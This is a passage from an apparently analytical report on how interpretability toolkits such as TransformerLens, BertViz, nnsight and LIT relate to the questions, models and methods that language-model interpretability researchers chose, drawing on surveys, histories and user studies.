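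circuit-tracer doesn't fit neatly on either side. It explains one prediction at a time, as a saliency map does, but in terms of internal steps that only a specialist is likely to want.

The more widely applicable tools also give researchers less control over a model's internals. LIT works with almost any model and task but can't change activations. TransformerLens can change them but needs an adapter for each architecture. Libraries like TransformerLens also leave more work to the user. Poché and colleagues divide libraries into attribution and mechanistic ones, and break the search for concepts in a model into several steps. In their comparison, TransformerLens and nnsight cover only the first step, which is to split the model and record its activations. Users need other software to learn the concepts, label them and measure their importance.

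### Why so many studies of attention?

Researchers may choose a question because it is important or because they have a tool that makes it easy to answer. If ease matters a great deal, we would expect far more research on what is easy to extract than on what is hard to extract.

Early research on BERT fits this prediction. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies. Its chapter on where BERT stores linguistic knowledge has sections on embeddings, attention heads and layers, but none on the feed-forward blocks. Hugging Face's library returned attention weights and hidden states on request, but researchers had to write a hook to get the feed-forward neuron activations.

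Rogers and colleagues give a different reason for attention's popularity: an attention weight seems to have a clear meaning. A neuron's activation has no obvious meaning. A line between two words also looks a lot like a grammatical relation, and many of these researchers were looking for grammar. Attention would probably have attracted them even if it had been harder to extract. Hugging Face had also added some of this access for people who were already studying BERT, so the tools were partly a response to existing interest.

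Interest in attention also predates the toolkits. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research on language models, that researchers had used attention to explain recurrent networks since 2015. Raganato and Tiedemann sorted the attention heads of transformers into types in 2018, and BertViz's code repository dates only from December of that year. But Jones's display already existed by then, so we can't rule out that it drew people to the subject.

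*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), which the three reviewers wrote with Alexey Romanov, is an example of a study that started from a question. Its stated motive was that nobody knew which mechanisms made BERT work so well. The researchers chose a set of linguistic features and then tested whether the attention weights captured them. They also switched attention heads off, which none of the early attention toolkits could do, and this improved BERT's performance by up to 3.2 percentage points on some tasks.

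The review gives better evidence that tools affected the quality of the research. Rogers and colleagues cite BertViz and exBERT among a growing number of visualization tools, and warn that researchers typically use visualizations for qualitative analysis, "often with cherry-picked examples". They also found far fewer papers about which knowledge BERT uses than about which knowledge it contains. BertViz and exBERT can't show which knowledge BERT uses because they don't let researchers intervene on the model. But many of the studies in the review trained classifiers on hidden states, which doesn't require a visualization toolkit. Most of those studies didn't test whether BERT used the information either.

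### The models researchers chose

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built nnsight, raised a related concern, that interpretability researchers were studying models far behind the best ones available. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of how transformer language models work. They removed surveys, library reports and other works without experiments, along with studies that used only closed models, custom models or other architectures, and anything from before 2019, which left 184 papers.

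For each paper, the researchers recorded the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. Some models, mostly relatives of BERT, had no published score, so they estimated one from models of similar size. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much more capable open models were available.

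They also found that in 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. In 2024 the ratio was 10.3, though it had reached 67.7 in one of the years between.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure are partly to blame. Their paper also presents nnsight and NDIF as the remedy, so they had an interest in this explanation, but others agree. *eDIF* (2025), which describes a European counterpart to NDIF, notes that TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit all require researchers to host the model themselves. General-purpose supercomputers such as LUMI aren't designed for interactive work on a model's internals, and smaller groups also face limits on funding and access.

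This is mainly an argument about hardware. A researcher with one ordinary GPU will choose a small model whichever library they use. The survey compares models and doesn't break the papers down by library, so it can't show whether TransformerLens users, for example, chose smaller models than people with the same hardware who wrote their own hooks.

Researchers also have good scientific reasons to study a small model, since they can check new results against earlier ones and run many more interventions for the same money. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how language models handle facts and counterfactuals. To match that study, it uses GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, both from TransformerLens, and it adds Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the results generalize. The earlier study determined the library and the first two models, so counting papers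 that used TransformerLens with GPT-2 would not show much about whether the library led researchers to the model or the reverse.

The 184 papers also come from the bibliography of a single review, which predates several of the systems described above for working with larger models. Work on some of the papers from early 2023 probably began before the better open models came out.

### Methods that came before their tools

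For the main methods in this report, the questions came before the toolkits, so researchers probably didn't get the questions from the toolkits.

| Method | First described | Toolkit that made it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings of attention in transformers | 2017 | BertViz, 2019 |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | AllenNLP Interpret, 2019 |
| Logit lens | 2020 | Ecco, 2021 |
| Activation patching | 2020 | TransformerLens, 2022 |
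| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | circuit-tracer, May 2025 |

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that two groups, including Vig and colleagues, applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020. They note that Nanda's guide to the field credited the technique to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on where GPT-2 stores facts.

Nanda and the pyvene and nnsight teams all built their libraries for research they already wanted to do, which also suggests that the research questions came before the tools.

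Dumas similarly writes that early mechanistic interpretability relied on manual PyTorch hooks, and that specialized libraries appeared as the field matured. Dumas's example, Anthropic's 2021 work on transformers, is imperfect because Anthropic's team already had Garçon. A better example is Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 experiment on singular and plural verbs, which changed a model's hidden states four years before TransformerLens existed.

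So the toolkits didn't originate these methods, but they could still have a large effect on how many people later use a method and which models they use it on. Once a library can patch GPT-2 in a few lines of code, a student with a week to spare is more likely to patch GPT-2 than to adapt the code to another architecture. This seems quite likely, particularly in research that repeats a known experiment with one change, but the chronology can't confirm it.

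A better test would check whether studies of an architecture become more common after a library adds support for it, compared with similar architectures that the library doesn't support. TransformerBridge, which added many architectures to TransformerLens in 2026, would be a good case to test. Developers tend to add the models that users request, so the comparison would have to account for existing demand.

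### Two communities with different questions

Much of the difference between the two families of tools may reflect who built them. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that study the same models. One grew out of NLP and published at conferences such as ACL, which gave interpretability its own track in 2020. The other began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts that started in March 2020, and has said he meant it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly doubted.

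In 2021, Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Many newcomers joined interpretability research because they thought advanced AI could be catastrophic and that understanding it would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw them. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

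Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use:

- research that explains a model's output through causes inside the model
- any research that looks at a model's internals
- research by people from the mechanistic community
- any interpretability research at all

The tools show how much these definitions differ. A BertViz drawing meets the second definition but not the first, because it doesn't test causes. The study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues meets the first but not the third, because they came from the NLP community. The original contrast with saliency is also weaker now that mechanistic researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

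This history offers another explanation for what researchers studied. People who worry about advanced AI have a reason to look for hidden mechanisms whether or not TransformerLens exists, and people trained in linguistics have a reason to look for syntax. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability, which gave NLP researchers a financial incentive to adopt the label. Their history is by two participants and based on papers and public posts, so it can't measure how much each influence contributed.

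They also predicted that safety researchers might one day lose interest in the approach. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently changed priorities, which partly supports this prediction. Anthropic's reasons had little to do with the available software.

The division persists in how people define the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review focused mainly on work from 2025 and 2026, includes circuits, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and steering. It excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that only alter a model's input, which would leave out much of what people do with LIT.

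### How analysis research influenced NLP

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied whether research of this kind affects the rest of NLP. They collected every paper from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers that these cited or that cited them, 185,384 in all. They also surveyed 138 people and classified the themes of 556 papers. They define interpretability and analysis broadly, to include studies of how models behave as well as what happens inside them.

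Most citations to analysis papers came from outside the subfield. In the survey, 91% of respondents who worked on analysis said it gave them research ideas, as did 60% of other respondents. Most respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without analysis work, but not impossible. Those who worked on analysis rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

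Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from other subfields that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited analysis papers. More than a third proposed new methods, for example to reduce bias. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield weren't strongly influenced by any analysis paper.

These results make it more plausible that toolkits could affect research indirectly, by helping to produce findings that others build on. But they concern findings and concepts, and don't show how many of the findings depended on a particular tool. One of the influential papers is Geva and colleagues' 2021 account of feed-forward layers, which earlier studies had neglected, as key-value memories. Ecco came out the same year, so it is unlikely to have prompted this work.

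The numbers also have weaknesses. A classifier assigned most papers to subfields with only moderate accuracy (an F1 of 0.61), though it did better at separating analysis from everything else. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. The citation data leave out most of the blogs and forums where the mechanistic community published.

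### When a chart discourages further questions

A tool can also affect research by making people stop too early. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six people about common problems in their work, then planted six such problems in a dataset and model that predicted income from census records. Eleven people explored the model with either SHAP or InterpretML's generalized additive model, which is easy to plot because it adds up a separate curve for each input.

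The researchers counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Planted problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 |
| A few errors weren't enough to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages among high earners had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| The data included education twice | 3 |
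| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

Participants did best on the 1994 problem, but the researchers had asked them directly whether the model would work on current data. When they had to spot the problem in a chart, most missed it. Yet on average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the artificial jump in income at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

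Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them false charts, with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicions. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

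The study shows that people can have a chart of a problem in front of them and still not ask about it. It doesn't show that the tools made them worse at finding problems, because every participant used one. Both tools displayed tabular data, so the exact numbers may not apply to BertViz or LIT. But the mistake resembles the one Rogers and colleagues warned about with attention drawings, and a picture of attention is arguably harder to check than a plot of income against age.

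### Agents with a fixed set of tools

AI agents offer a newer way to see the effect of tools, because a developer decides exactly which ones an agent gets. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the agent chooses at each step from a set of functions built on TransformerLens. These include the logit lens and measures of attention, and the agent can also write pairs of prompts for activation patching. The paper justifies the attention measures by citing studies from 2019 to 2022 that used them, including those by Clark and colleagues and Vig and colleagues. Methods that became popular with human researchers have therefore become the standard options for agents.

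An agent with a fixed set of tools is much more limited than a person using a library, who can always write a new hook. The evaluation also constrains the agent, because a second model checks whether the agent's hypothesis matches one of the descriptions in the original human study. An agent that found a correct but different explanation might get no credit.

Giving an agent more freedom doesn't necessarily lead it to ask better questions. In Khan and colleagues' test, Claude Code could choose its own methods but intervened on the model in only about half of the cases.
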